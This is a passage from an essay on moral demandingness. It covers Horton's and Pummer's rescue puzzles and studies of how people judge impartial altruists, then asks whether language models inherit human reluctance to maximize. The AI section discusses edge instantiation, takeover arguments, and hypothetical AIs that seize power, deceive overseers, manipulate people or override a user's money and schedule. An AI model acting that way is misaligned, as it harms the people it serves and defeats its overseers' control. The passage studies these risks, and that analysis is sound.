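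If Joe has more reason overall to keep his kidney, giving it to Sally is permissible but apparently unreasonable. Kagan raised this problem in 1984 about a similar proposal by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, on which a person's reasons to pursue her own ambitions can outweigh her reasons to help others. A defender of Portmore can reply that the reasons on each side are often close enough for either choice to be reasonable. That seems true of donating a kidney, though perhaps not of a soldier throwing himself on a grenade.

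### Both children or neither

All these theories face a puzzle that Joe Horton published in 2017. A building is about to collapse on two children. Joan can do nothing, or she can let the building crush her arms and save either one child or both. It seems permissible for her to do nothing, because losing her arms is such a large sacrifice. It also seems permissible to save both. But it seems wrong to save only one, since she could save the other without any further sacrifice.

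Scheffler's prerogative gives these answers. If Joan's arms are worth 30 to her and she does nothing, the children lose 200. That is less than ten times what she would sacrifice by saving them, so she may keep her arms. If she saves one child when she could have saved both, a child loses 100 and she spares herself nothing, so the prerogative cannot justify her choice, however large the multiple. Portmore's rankings give the same result, because saving both children ranks above saving one on both rankings, but need not rank above doing nothing on both.

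Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why these judgements are consistent. Joan's permission protects only her interest in keeping her arms. Once she makes the sacrifice, she has nothing left to weigh against the second child's life, so she has a duty to save both.

The puzzle is what Joan should do if she is not going to save both children, perhaps because she dislikes one of them. Horton thought that a person ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. This implies that Joan ought to save neither child rather than save only one. But a moral theory should surely not discourage someone from saving a child's life.

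Horton's solution was that people may do nothing only if they are unwilling to make the sacrifice. Because Joan is willing to lose her arms for one child, she ought to save both, and if she won't do that, she ought to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with this. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, so on Horton's view no such act goes beyond duty. The view also implies that if one person is willing to help but keeps her arms after agonizing over it, and another keeps his without a second thought, only the first has done wrong.

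Pummer rejects Horton's principle, which produced the puzzle. The principle works in ordinary cases. If you can say something nice, something nasty or nothing, and you aren't going to say anything nice, you should say nothing. But suppose that pressing a button would save a hundred children and drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you would die in agony. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. You are permitted to press neither, but pressing the first is wrong because the second would also save the foot without harming you any more. Horton's principle then has the absurd implication that if you aren't going to press the second button, you ought to let the hundred children die.

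In place of the principle, Pummer proposes conditional permissions. Joan ought to save both children or neither. If she is not going to save both, she may save one or neither. Saving only one is still wrong, because she could have saved both with the same sacrifice, but she is not required to leave both to die instead. If she could save three children with that sacrifice, she ought to save three or none. If she is not going to save three, she may save two or none, but she still may not save only one.

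This solution seems better than Horton's, but it has the uncomfortable implication that a woman who loses her arms to save one child has done wrong, while her neighbour who stayed on the pavement has not. Pummer answers that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one. Her act is wrong because she could have saved both children, but it is still far more heroic than standing by.

Suppose Joan could sacrifice her arms to save either one child or five others. Pummer thinks she should save the five or nobody, though he admits this is less obvious than when the one child is among the five, because here the one would die if she chose the five. He argues that saving the one instead of the five would be wrong if neither rescue required a sacrifice, and that requiring the same sacrifice for both doesn't change the comparison.

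Pummer and Horton both apply this to charity. Suppose that Daniel may keep the $4,500 that pays for his piano lessons and other pleasures, but decides to give it away. He can send it to a vaccination programme that would use it to save a child, or to a charity that needs $45,000 to save one. Either gift costs him the same, so it would be wrong to choose the weaker charity, even though he could permissibly have kept the money. So even people who have no duty to give can have a duty to choose the more effective charity if they do give.

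Pummer acknowledges that some non-consequentialists reject the premise that it is wrong to do much less good when doing more would require no greater sacrifice and nothing else differs. The condition that nothing else differs also matters in practice. If Daniel wants to support the hospice that nursed his father, he would give up something besides $4,500 by sending the money elsewhere, and a prerogative might permit him to avoid that sacrifice too. A prerogative would hardly cover a donor who picked the less effective charity because he liked its advertisement. Even then, Pummer's view permits him to give to that charity if he isn't going to give to the better one.

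## How ordinary people judge impartial and self-sacrificing agents

Wolf relied on what "we" admire when she argued that people have no good reason to want to be moral saints. Williams similarly relied on what a wife might hope about her husband's motives. Psychologists have since asked thousands of people to judge someone who puts strangers ahead of her family. On the whole, people think she is about as moral as anyone else and would make a worse friend or wife but a perfectly good president.

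### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Psychologists long measured utilitarian thinking with cases like the runaway trolley. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that these cases cover only half of utilitarianism, because a person can be willing to push a man off a footbridge without caring about distant strangers. Earlier studies had linked that willingness to psychopathic traits. Kahane and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire with two scales. The impartial beneficence scale measures readiness to make sacrifices for other people, whoever they are, and the instrumental harm scale measures readiness to harm some people to help a greater number.

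One statement on the beneficence scale is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency. Another, close to Singer's argument, is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could do others a great deal of good. A typical statement on the harm scale is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is a necessary means to helping several others. People mark their agreement from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Kahane and colleagues began with 94 statements and asked 11 philosophers, including Singer, Kagan and Norcross, to comment on them. They then tested 77 statements on 960 people online and kept nine, five for beneficence and four for harm.

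The average person mildly disagrees with both halves of utilitarianism. The 960 people averaged 3.75 on beneficence and 3.37 on harm, and a second group of 282 averaged 3.65 and 3.31. In each group, 16 per cent averaged at least 5 on beneficence, so clear support for it is unusual but not extraordinary. The two scales were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75. Philosophers tend to accept or reject both halves together, but other people treat them as separate. Someone who is appalled by the utilitarian at the footbridge may therefore not object to Julia Wise paying for mosquito nets.

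The beneficence scale is a rough measure of impartiality. According to *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, three of its five statements concern duties to help, one is that failing to act is as wrong as acting badly, and only one rules out favouring people close to us. Someone who strongly agreed with the three about helping and strongly disagreed with the other two would score 4.6, well above average, even though they put their family first. The averages therefore don't show whether people object more to the size of the sacrifice or to giving strangers equal weight.

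*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2021) has the largest sample, 15,420 people from ten Latin American countries recruited in May 2020. All but 977 were from Argentina, and they were recruited through the social media accounts of two popular science projects, so they do not represent the region. The scores were standardized, so they show how attitudes go together but not how high people score on average. The beneficence and harm scales were again almost unrelated (correlation 0.13). People who scored high on beneficence tended to put public health before privacy and business, but they opposed giving ventilators to younger patients first. People who scored high on harm were more willing to put the young first. The same pattern appeared among 1,300 people chosen to represent the United States by age, gender and ethnicity.

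Researchers have also translated the scale into Chinese, and *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts it for language models. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, which used the Chinese version, reports that people who identify with all humanity distinguish less between those close to them and those far away. Kahane and colleagues had found a related pattern in their own sample, where such people scored higher on beneficence.

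### A grandson's car or polio vaccines

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber et al., 2018) reports four online studies in which 2,086 participants judged people who live by a moral principle, rather than saying whether they agreed with the principle themselves. In one case, Amy has $500 and can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy polio vaccinations for children in poor countries. In another, she can either spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or help rebuild homes after a flood. Participants read what someone had decided or recommended, with a short reason, and then rated that person.

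About four in five participants thought the money should go to the grandson. They were much more evenly divided over the weekend, when only 55 per cent chose the mother. Their ratings of the two kinds of agent differed as follows:

| Study | More loyal | More moral | Better friend | Better spouse | Better boss | Better political leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
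| 2 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.13 | −0.16 |

Each figure is the gap between the two average ratings, divided by the typical spread of ratings. A positive figure means the person who chose family was rated more favourably, and a negative figure means the person who chose strangers was. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gaps below 0.2 here could easily be due to chance.

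Participants rated the impartial agent clearly lower as a friend or spouse, though the difference was modest in absolute terms. In the first study she scored 5.05 out of 7 as a friend, against 6.10 for the person who chose family, and her ratings for both roles were above the midpoint in all four studies. Participants judged the two agents about equally moral in three of the four studies. In the fourth, they rated the impartial agent slightly less moral but more altruistic in her motives. Participants judged an agent who approved of killing someone to save others much more harshly, with lower ratings on almost everything.

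Everett and colleagues also let people play for small sums with someone who had judged one of these cases. Participants could send up to 30 cents to the other player, who would receive double and could return some of it. They sent an average of 18.5 cents to players who had favoured family and 18.6 cents to those who had favoured strangers. In a different game, just over 70 per cent cooperated with either kind of player, but when asked, 62 per cent said they would rather have played with the one who had favoured family.

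Impartiality seems to be an asset for leaders in many countries. In 2021, Everett and colleagues published an experiment in which 23,929 people in 22 countries considered dilemmas such as whether a leader should reserve scarce medicine for the country's own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good. Participants placed more trust in leaders who took the impartial view, and less in leaders who accepted harming some people to save a greater number.

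### Helping a stranger instead of a relative

Amy neglects her grandson and also does more good by it. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) separated these two factors by comparing help for one stranger with the same help for one relative. When only one person needed help, participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. When both needed it, they thought worse of someone who chose the stranger. The good deeds were ordinary courtesies, such as helping someone move into a flat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes a ‘Good Samaritan’ Good?*

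These judgements fit Urmson's picture of acts beyond duty. People expect help within a family, so it earns little praise, whereas helping a stranger earns extra praise if the helper has first met their obligations. Joan will impress people if she cooks at the shelter on a free Thursday, but much less if her brother is waiting for her in hospital. McManus and colleagues also found that the preference reversed for people in roles that require impartiality. Participants thought better of those who helped the stranger, as most people would of a referee who gave a penalty against his daughter's team.

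In *What We Owe to Family*, an impartial theory gave no reason to prefer the stranger. *Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) tested choices in which helping someone distant would do more good but leave someone closer worse off. Across four studies, people found such help less morally acceptable. They also expected the helper's relationships to suffer, and they cooperated less with the helper as a result. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the finding that people judge Amy and her impartial counterpart about equally moral. Everett and colleagues asked mainly about the agent's character, while Law and colleagues asked about the act, and people may well think that a good person has made the wrong choice.

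People can think badly of a donor even when the donation takes nothing from a relative. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* reports seven studies in which people rated donors who weigh the cost-effectiveness of charities as less moral, and as less desirable partners, than donors who empathize with the recipients. Daniel would probably look better if a photograph moved him to give $4,500 than if he compared what each charity achieves per dollar before giving. People expect to be judged this way, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to choose causes that evoke more empathy but do less good for the money.

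This reaction resembles Williams's complaint about the extra thought, but it may rest partly on a mistake about what impartial people feel. According to Law (2026), scholars have increasingly treated empathy as biased and reasoning as the more reliable way to help distant people. Yet in Kahane and colleagues' sample, people with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence, so observers who assume an impartial donor is cold will often be wrong.

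### Loyalty, partner choice and reproach

Wolf and Williams would say that people react this way because the impartial agent lacks something valuable, such as loyalty or a rounded life. Everett and colleagues prefer an explanation based on partner choice. People want friends who will help them even when helping someone else would do more good, and a person who neglects her grandson to help strangers may one day neglect her friends too. Over many generations, people who showed partiality would have found partners more easily, which could explain why partial intuitions are so common. A less flattering explanation, which Wolf accepted as a partial account of how people react to saints, is that do-gooders make others feel judged.

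There is good evidence that people resent feeling judged. In 2012 Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters to write down the words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47 per cent wrote something negative. Their words were more negative the more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians more negatively if they had first been asked to imagine how vegetarians would judge meat eaters.

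Craig Parks and Asako Stone reported a similar result in 2010 in groups that shared a pool of resources. Participants wanted to expel a member who gave a lot to the pool and took little from it, even though everyone else gained by having him. Some complained that he set a standard they didn't want to meet, which fits the idea of reproach. Others saw him as breaking the group's rules, and they might have disliked any odd behaviour.

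Reactions of this kind vary widely between societies. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported results from 16 cities for similar games in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players in Boston and Melbourne rarely punished people who gave more than they did, but players in Athens and Muscat often did. Some of this was probably revenge, since generous players are often the ones who punish the stingy.

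The best way to detect defensiveness is to compare people whom a do-gooder makes look bad with people who merely watch. In 2008, Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez found that participants who had agreed to make a speech against their own convictions disliked someone who had refused on principle, while uninvolved observers preferred the person who refused. In another of their studies, the dislike did not appear if participants had first described a trait or value important to them. Observers had just as much reason to care about loyalty or to look for a good partner, so neither concern explains why only the participants who had gone along disliked the person who refused.

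Reproach explains the results about Amy less well. If participants had been defending themselves, they should have rated the impartial agent as less moral and doubted her motives. They should also have disliked her as a political leader, since a president who gives to strangers makes other people look bad at least as much as a friend who does so. Instead, they doubted her loyalty and her suitability for close relationships. Everett and colleagues also adjusted their results for the participants' own views about what Amy should do.

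It is harder to tell whether people favour loyalty because it has real value or because of partner choice, since both explanations predict that people will want a loyal friend. Both could also be true. People might value loyalty for its own sake because their ancestors did well by choosing loyal partners, much as they enjoy sweet food because sugar once helped people to survive. The results of McManus and colleagues suggest that people are at least thinking about obligations, since they approve of partiality in a brother and condemn it in an official. That makes their reaction more like a moral judgement than a preference for useful friends, though it doesn't show that they are right about the obligations.

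Research with children provides evidence against the idea that partial judgements are simply inborn. In 2022 the psychologist Julia Marshall and her colleagues published two studies of 1,140 children and adults, the second covering five societies. The younger children generally thought that parents, friends and strangers were all obliged to help someone in need. Older children and adults thought parents had the strongest obligation and strangers the weakest, though the difference was larger in some societies than in others. People seem to learn to limit their obligations as they grow up, but an evolved tendency can also appear late in development.

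If people treat partiality as a signal of a good partner, the signal seems to mislead them, at least about altruists who have made real sacrifices for strangers. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, asked the people closest to such altruists about their relationships. These partners reported relationships as good as other people's, and they were similarly altruistic themselves. But they may be unusual, because someone who minded coming second to strangers would probably have left the altruist or never married them. Wise's marriage to Kaufman, for example, works partly because he also wanted to give.

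Law (2025) compared effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, with "extraordinary altruists", such as people who give an organ to a stranger. Both groups scored higher than other people on impartial beneficence, but the effective altruists were also more willing than the others to accept instrumental harm. People with stronger family loyalty tended to be less impartially altruistic, as Williams might have expected, but those with stronger group loyalty tended to be more so. The tension with impartiality may therefore be specific to some loyalties, and a person like Joan could be devoted to her quartet without caring less about the shelter.

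These studies offer little support for Wolf's claim about a rounded life, mainly because hardly any of them tested it. The impartial agents they described neglected a relative, such as a grandson or a mother, rather than personal interests like playing the oboe or reading Victorian novels. To test the claim, researchers would have to describe someone who gives up every hobby to help strangers but still treats her family well, and ask people whether they would like to be her. They would also have to compare participants who had just spent money on a hobby with those who had not, because defensiveness could otherwise produce the same answers.

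### Whether arguments change what people do

Reflection alone does not seem to make people more impartial, though a particular argument might. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* cites an experiment that encouraged some people to rely on intuition and others to deliberate. Those who relied on intuition were less willing to accept instrumental harm, but no less willing to accept impartial beneficence. This suggests that resistance to impartiality does not come mainly from gut reactions.

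In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer tested whether an argument could change ordinary behaviour. They assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to read and discuss an article about either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had discussed meat thought it wrong to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29 per cent of the others. In campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. This is an impressive effect for one reading and a 50-minute class, although the students could also watch a video, which may have moved them more than the argument did. Eating meat less often is also far easier than giving up a third of one's income.

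Matthew Lindauer and his colleagues, again including Singer, tested the pond argument itself in 2020. Some participants read a version that also explained why evolution might have led people to favour those nearby. Others saw a picture of a single child in need. Both groups donated more than people who saw neither, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. Combining the argument with the picture did not increase donations significantly more than either alone.

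Because the results were similar, it is unclear what moved the people who read the argument, which also asks them to picture one child in a pond. *Distance, awareness/consideration*, a review of research on giving, describes three studies in which distance reduced people's willingness to help only when the victims were unidentified. Singer's readers may therefore give more partly because the drowning child makes distant children seem like individuals, not only because they accept his principle. In later experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, a story about a child whom a charity had helped also raised donations, while philosophical arguments did so only in some versions.

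Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find the argument that would persuade people to give the most to charity. Readers had a chance of winning $10 and could promise to donate some of it. Lindauer and Singer wrote the winning entry, about children going blind from a preventable infection. People who read it promised a little under $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 among those who read no argument for giving.

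The gain is real, but the money was a windfall that most readers would never receive, and nobody asked them for another $10 the following week. Readers who gave more could have been following Singer's moderate principle or feeling sorry for the children. The experiment did not test whether anyone came to accept the strong principle, under which Daniel has to keep giving until he is living in a rented room.

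Effective altruists score high on impartial beneficence, and many of them give at least a tenth of their income year after year. This does not show that the movement's arguments changed their minds, because people who already cared about strangers would be more likely to join. Testing whether the arguments did so would require following people from before they first read Singer and comparing their giving several years later with that of similar people who never read him.

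## Would an AI trained on human text inherit the resistance to moral maximization?

Most people who read Singer's argument give a little more to charity, if anything, and carry on with their lives. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text by such people, so they might pick up the same reluctance to act fully on a moral principle. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act on the right values, would welcome this because they have long worried about powerful systems that pursue a goal to its extreme.

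### Filling a cauldron

Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme way that the people who set it would reject. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry last edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2016, gives the example of a machine that has to fill a cauldron. Its owner expects it to add four buckets of water and stop, but if its score rises with the amount of water, it will score higher by flooding the workshop. If he forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build small helpers that build more helpers, which will flood the workshop instead. If he gives it full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more, it may still keep refilling the cauldron to raise the chance that it is full from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

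The owner wants a dry floor, but the machine's score doesn't depend on whether the floor is dry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that optimizers tend to push whatever their goal leaves out to an extreme value.

Wolf's moral saint resembles a mild human version of this. To someone trying to do the most moral good, playing the viola matters only as a means, so Joan would probably stop playing altogether if she maximized. One bookkeeper can't do much damage this way, but a very powerful AI that aimed at the greatest total good, as some formula defined it, could deprive everyone of pursuits like Joan's.

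A utilitarian will object that the correct formula gives music as much weight as it deserves. The danger is that the formula actually used will be slightly wrong. The Arbital entry accepts that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme solution would be exactly what people wanted.

### The hopeful argument

An AI might avoid such extremes because it had learned from people who avoid them. The argument runs as follows:

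1. People learn their values from examples and hold them inexactly, not as a formula to maximize.
2. When people meet an argument for a moral extreme, most of them recoil.
3. They have recorded this recoil in a great deal of text.
4. AI systems that learn from the text acquire the recoil.
5. Therefore such systems will tend not to push moral principles to extremes.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, but alignment researchers have defended parts of it. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that people form their values through a fairly simple process, and that developers might guide a similar process in AI. According to a summary of the essay, he also expects learning from human text to make AI systems more like people.

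People plausibly learn many of their values as they grow up, including the limits on their obligations. But inexact values may be safe in people partly because people have little power. Daniel can give away his salary or keep it, and neither choice will do much harm. Nobody knows how moderate he would be if he could easily rearrange the world economy.

People recoil from some extremes of moral maximization more than others. They clearly dislike the idea of harming some people to help more, but they are less hostile to impartial concern for strangers and often prefer it in a political leader. An AI that serves millions of strangers is more like an official than a friend, so if it took human reactions as its guide, it might conclude that it should be strictly impartial.

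The written record is also lopsided, because philosophers write at length about Singer's pond and biographers write about Gandhi, but few people write about going to a rehearsal without feeling guilty. However, gardeners and violists have written a great deal of advice about roses and bow hair without apologizing for the time they spend on them. A model could learn from this advice that people assume they are allowed to have hobbies.

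### Knowing about the recoil and sharing it

The hardest premise to defend is that AI systems acquire the recoil. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, explains that developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reinforce the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

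To predict text well, a model has to continue an essay by Singer as competently as one by a critic of his. Pre-training can therefore teach a model to predict people's resistance to moral maximization without giving it that resistance. Post-training might do more to instill it, but raters have little reason to reward an assistant for limiting its own efforts. They would mark it down for deciding that two-thirds of a task was enough. So even if a model picked up the human habit of stopping short, post-training might weaken that habit.

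Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about what models take from human text. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. But he points out that AI systems need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not make humans aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently they had no concept of genetic fitness.

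Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answer this point in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce Shakespeare. Someone who will settle for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct the typing errors has astronomically better chances, but still no realistic hope of getting it.

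Carlsmith reconstructs the book's main argument roughly as follows. Current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training. The world such a system would most want is worthless by human standards. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world. A reluctance to maximize might be among its drives, but on this view it would be a distorted copy of the human one and would have to hold back all the others.

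The monkey example shows that a chance can improve enormously and still be tiny, but it doesn't show that this chance is tiny. Unlike a monkey's typing, which has no connection with Shakespeare, a language model's training depends on human writing at every step. Carlsmith adds that people who treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence of alien motives should also count its good behaviour as evidence about its motives. He still finds it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives and that more powerful ones will too.

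### Verdict, reason and disposition

An AI could inherit part of the human attitude without the rest. It might learn the verdict that nobody has to be a moral saint. It might also learn a reason for the verdict, such as the value of Joan's music. Or it might become disposed to act on the verdict and stop short of extremes in its own choices.

A person can accept the verdict and the reason without having the disposition, or the reverse. A doctor may tell her colleagues that they are entitled to their holidays and explain well why rest matters, yet never take a day off herself. A small child who gives away half her sweets and keeps the rest has the disposition, although she has probably never thought about what she owes to others.

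A language model that answers that Joan may go to rehearsal, and cites Wolf, has shown that it can give the verdict and a reason for it. This reveals little about how it would run a charity's budget for a year if instructed to save as many lives as it could, and that disposition matters most for edge instantiation.

### What an AI has to lose

Wolf, Williams and the defenders of the demandingness objection wrote about people. Extending their arguments to machines is an inference they did not make, and it creates a serious problem for the hopeful argument.

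Wolf judged the moral saint by what makes a human life good, including pursuits such as playing the oboe. It would be strange to fault a language model's existence for lacking such pursuits. If the model has no life of its own to enrich, it has nothing to weigh against doing more good.

Williams argued that without ground projects people would have no reason to go on living or to care about morality. An AI may not need a reason to go on, and its developers can make it behave morally without giving it something to live for. It could have convictions, like George's opposition to chemical weapons, but a conviction that it should maximize the good would be as much its own as any other.

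The demandingness objection depends on what the agent has to give up, and so do most theories that limit moral requirements. Scheffler's prerogative lets a person multiply her own losses, perhaps by ten, before weighing them against other people's. If an AI would lose nothing, its multiplied loss is still zero, so it must do whatever is best. Portmore's two rankings of acts would coincide for an agent with no reasons of its own to weigh against its moral reasons, so it too would have to do whatever is best. On Hooker's view, people may keep some of their money largely because a stricter rule would be hard to teach. If developers could easily teach an AI the stricter rule, that reason would not apply to it.

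A satisficing theory would let an AI do less than the best, because the permission doesn't depend on what the agent would sacrifice by doing more. But this kind of moderation is unattractive, because it would let the AI leave some children to drown when it could save them without any sacrifice.

An AI could therefore learn everything people believe about moral saints and still conclude that it is not permitted to stop trying to do more good. It could reason that people may stop because continuing would require them to sacrifice something, whereas it would sacrifice nothing. The AI would understand the human verdict but apply the usual justification for it to an unusual agent.

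This assumes that the AI has no interests. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention that some AI systems might be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally, and might deserve some say over their own values. Such a system could have something to lose. But if its moderation depended on having something to lose, it would become less moderate whenever its developers made its work more pleasant.

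### Limits that do not depend on the agent's life

The people an AI affects still have lives and projects, and its choices can require sacrifices from them. Suppose Joan, who plays viola in a quartet, lets an AI manage her money and diary. It cancels the £200 repair of her viola, gives the money to charity and signs her up to cook at the shelter every Thursday. Joan has lost her place in the quartet, although the AI has given up nothing, and all three complaints apply to what it has done to her.

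Queloz gives a related reason to leave such decisions to Joan. He quotes Williams's remark that "my life, my action, is quite irreducibly mine". He thinks that even if an adviser knew everything Joan cared about, she would still have to decide for herself what was most important to her now. If she did whatever the adviser recommended, she would still have to decide to follow its advice, and when and how.

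However, a maximizing AI would already have counted Joan's loss and found that other people gained more. Her option to keep the £200 doesn't help her either, because an option is only a permission. It means she does no wrong by keeping the money, but it doesn't follow that others do wrong by taking it. To protect her, the AI needs a constraint against taking it. Scheffler's original theory included options but no constraints, so it would have allowed the AI to take her money for the charity if this had the best results.

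Constraints don't depend on what the agent has to lose. If a man took £100 from a neighbour's wallet to give to charity, few people would excuse him because he had no projects of his own, and an AI without a life of its own has no better excuse. People also object more to harming some for the sake of others than to impartial generosity, so constraints may be the easier part of human morality for a model to learn from text. An AI convinced of act consequentialism would still reject constraints, which Scheffler also rejected, so someone would have to persuade it that they were justified or train it to respect them anyway.

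Carlsmith's view of safety relies on motives of this kind. He thinks it matters more that an AI rejects certain actions, such as seizing power or deceiving its overseers, than that it wants the same long-term outcomes as people do. Its reasons could be quite unlike human ones, as long as it rejects these actions in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

But an AI could obey every familiar constraint and still go to extremes. It might never take a penny from Joan without her agreement, but spend months persuading her, with true statements and good arguments, to give up the quartet. If it did the same with a million people, it could change a society. Carlsmith singles out manipulation as a concept that very capable AI systems will have to extend, in ways that people would endorse, to new cases, including some that people cannot follow. People have had little practice in judging when patient,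 truthful persuasion by something much cleverer than they are becomes manipulation.

A learned disposition can also work before anyone has justified it. Children learn not to hit long before they can say what is wrong with it. An AI could likewise stop at four buckets, or at a reasonable amount of advice, without a theory of why it may stop. Utilitarians who recommend honesty and affection as decision procedures accept that people can behave well without consulting the criterion of right.

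Carlsmith also suggests that a concept that regulates an AI's behaviour is likely to be safer than one the AI tries to maximize, because maximizing tends to lead to strange borderline cases. Someone who lets honesty regulate what she says will avoid lying to her friends, whereas someone who tries to maximize honesty might phone strangers to tell them true things. Similarly, an AI could use its idea of moral goodness to rule out bad actions and choose among decent ones, without searching for the best action. It would then be more like Adams's saints than Wolf's, since Adams's saints can take a nap without asking whether they could be doing something better.

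The distinction is useful but doesn't remove the danger. As Carlsmith recognizes, an AI that also has long-term goals may look for the permitted strategy closest to the forbidden one, like the machine that obeyed the weight limit by building small helpers. The disposition to stop has to limit how hard the AI pursues its goals as well as which means it uses.

### If the AI takes Singer seriously

If an AI inherits people's resistance to moral extremes without a reason for it, that resistance may not survive much reflection. The AI's training text also contains arguments against the resistance, including Singer's pond example and Sobel's question about why Joe's kidney should count for more than Sally's life. People who can't answer Sobel usually still keep both kidneys, but an AI might be less stubborn. It might also suspect that people defend the permission to do less than the best because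 they benefit from it, and so give less weight to what they wrote.

Dale and Saad examine a more general threat, evolutionary debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by showing that natural selection shaped it without tracking the truth. In one of their examples, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has any justification for it. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution undermines egoistic values in this way but not universal benevolence. An AI that accepted this argument might come to see much of the human resistance to Singer as a product of evolution that lacks justification in the same way.

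The AI could also apply such reasoning to itself. Dale and Saad point out that it would know that people had shaped its values, and that people often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. If it decided that it was reluctant to maximize only because raters had rewarded reluctance, this would discredit its concern for strangers just as much, because that concern came from the same text and raters. Such debunking gives an AI a reason to doubt its values in general, but no particular reason to become a maximizer.

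A capable AI may still make the mistake. Dale and Saad imagine developers who train one to accept debunking arguments against prejudice, such as the argument that people undervalue animals because of an evolved tendency to favour their own group. The AI might then apply the same reasoning to friends and family, and abandon justified beliefs about their importance. Deleting the arguments from its training data would be unlikely to prevent this, because the premises are scattered across too many texts, an AI with internet access would probably find them, and one that noticed the omission might infer that the missing arguments were good.

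Dale and Saad conclude that developers should prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly won't make a dangerous AI safe. They also want people to be able to correct the AI's mistakes later. But from Singer's point of view, an AI that was too slow to accept a sound argument for helping strangers would leave people to die in the meantime.

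Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks instead of to a single system. The members might include a utilitarian, a believer in moral constraints and a defender of common sense, and the parliament could act only if a majority, or all of them, agreed. If an argument converted one member to an extreme view, the parliament would then usually do nothing. In one suggested test, the members vote on whether to kill a person, who does not really exist, in return for a slightly larger budget. The proposal assumes that doing nothing is safe for the time being. Dale and Saad admit that this is false in combat or on a motorway, and it is also false in Singer's pond case, where doing nothing lets a child drown.

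### Whether values should be consistent

Reflection also changes people's values by removing inconsistencies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that truths, unlike lies, fit together in a web. If so, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz agrees that this could work for subjects such as geography, where anyone who accepts that Paris is west of Prague but denies that Prague is east of Paris has made a mistake.

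Queloz doubts that values fit together in this way. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that they can't be measured against one another in a common unit. When loyalty conflicts with honesty, both values can be real, and a person may rightly choose one and still regret what she had to give up. On this view, an AI shouldn't treat every conflict between values as an error to eliminate, because doing so would distort the values it was trying to learn.

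An AI that did want to eliminate such conflicts would find utilitarianism convenient, since the theory turns every conflict into a comparison of amounts of well-being. According to Queloz, this promise of consistency attracts the psychologist Joshua Greene to a utilitarian approach to AI. A wish for consistency may also explain why moral philosophers, unlike other people, tend to accept or reject impartial beneficence and instrumental harm together, though philosophers may differ from other people in other ways too. A model that learned to reason like philosophers might also link the two, and lose the ordinary person's ability to admire Julia Wise without approving of the man who pushes someone off a footbridge. In a companion paper, Queloz (2025) argues that the demand for systematic thought needs limits, which depend on the reasons for being systematic.

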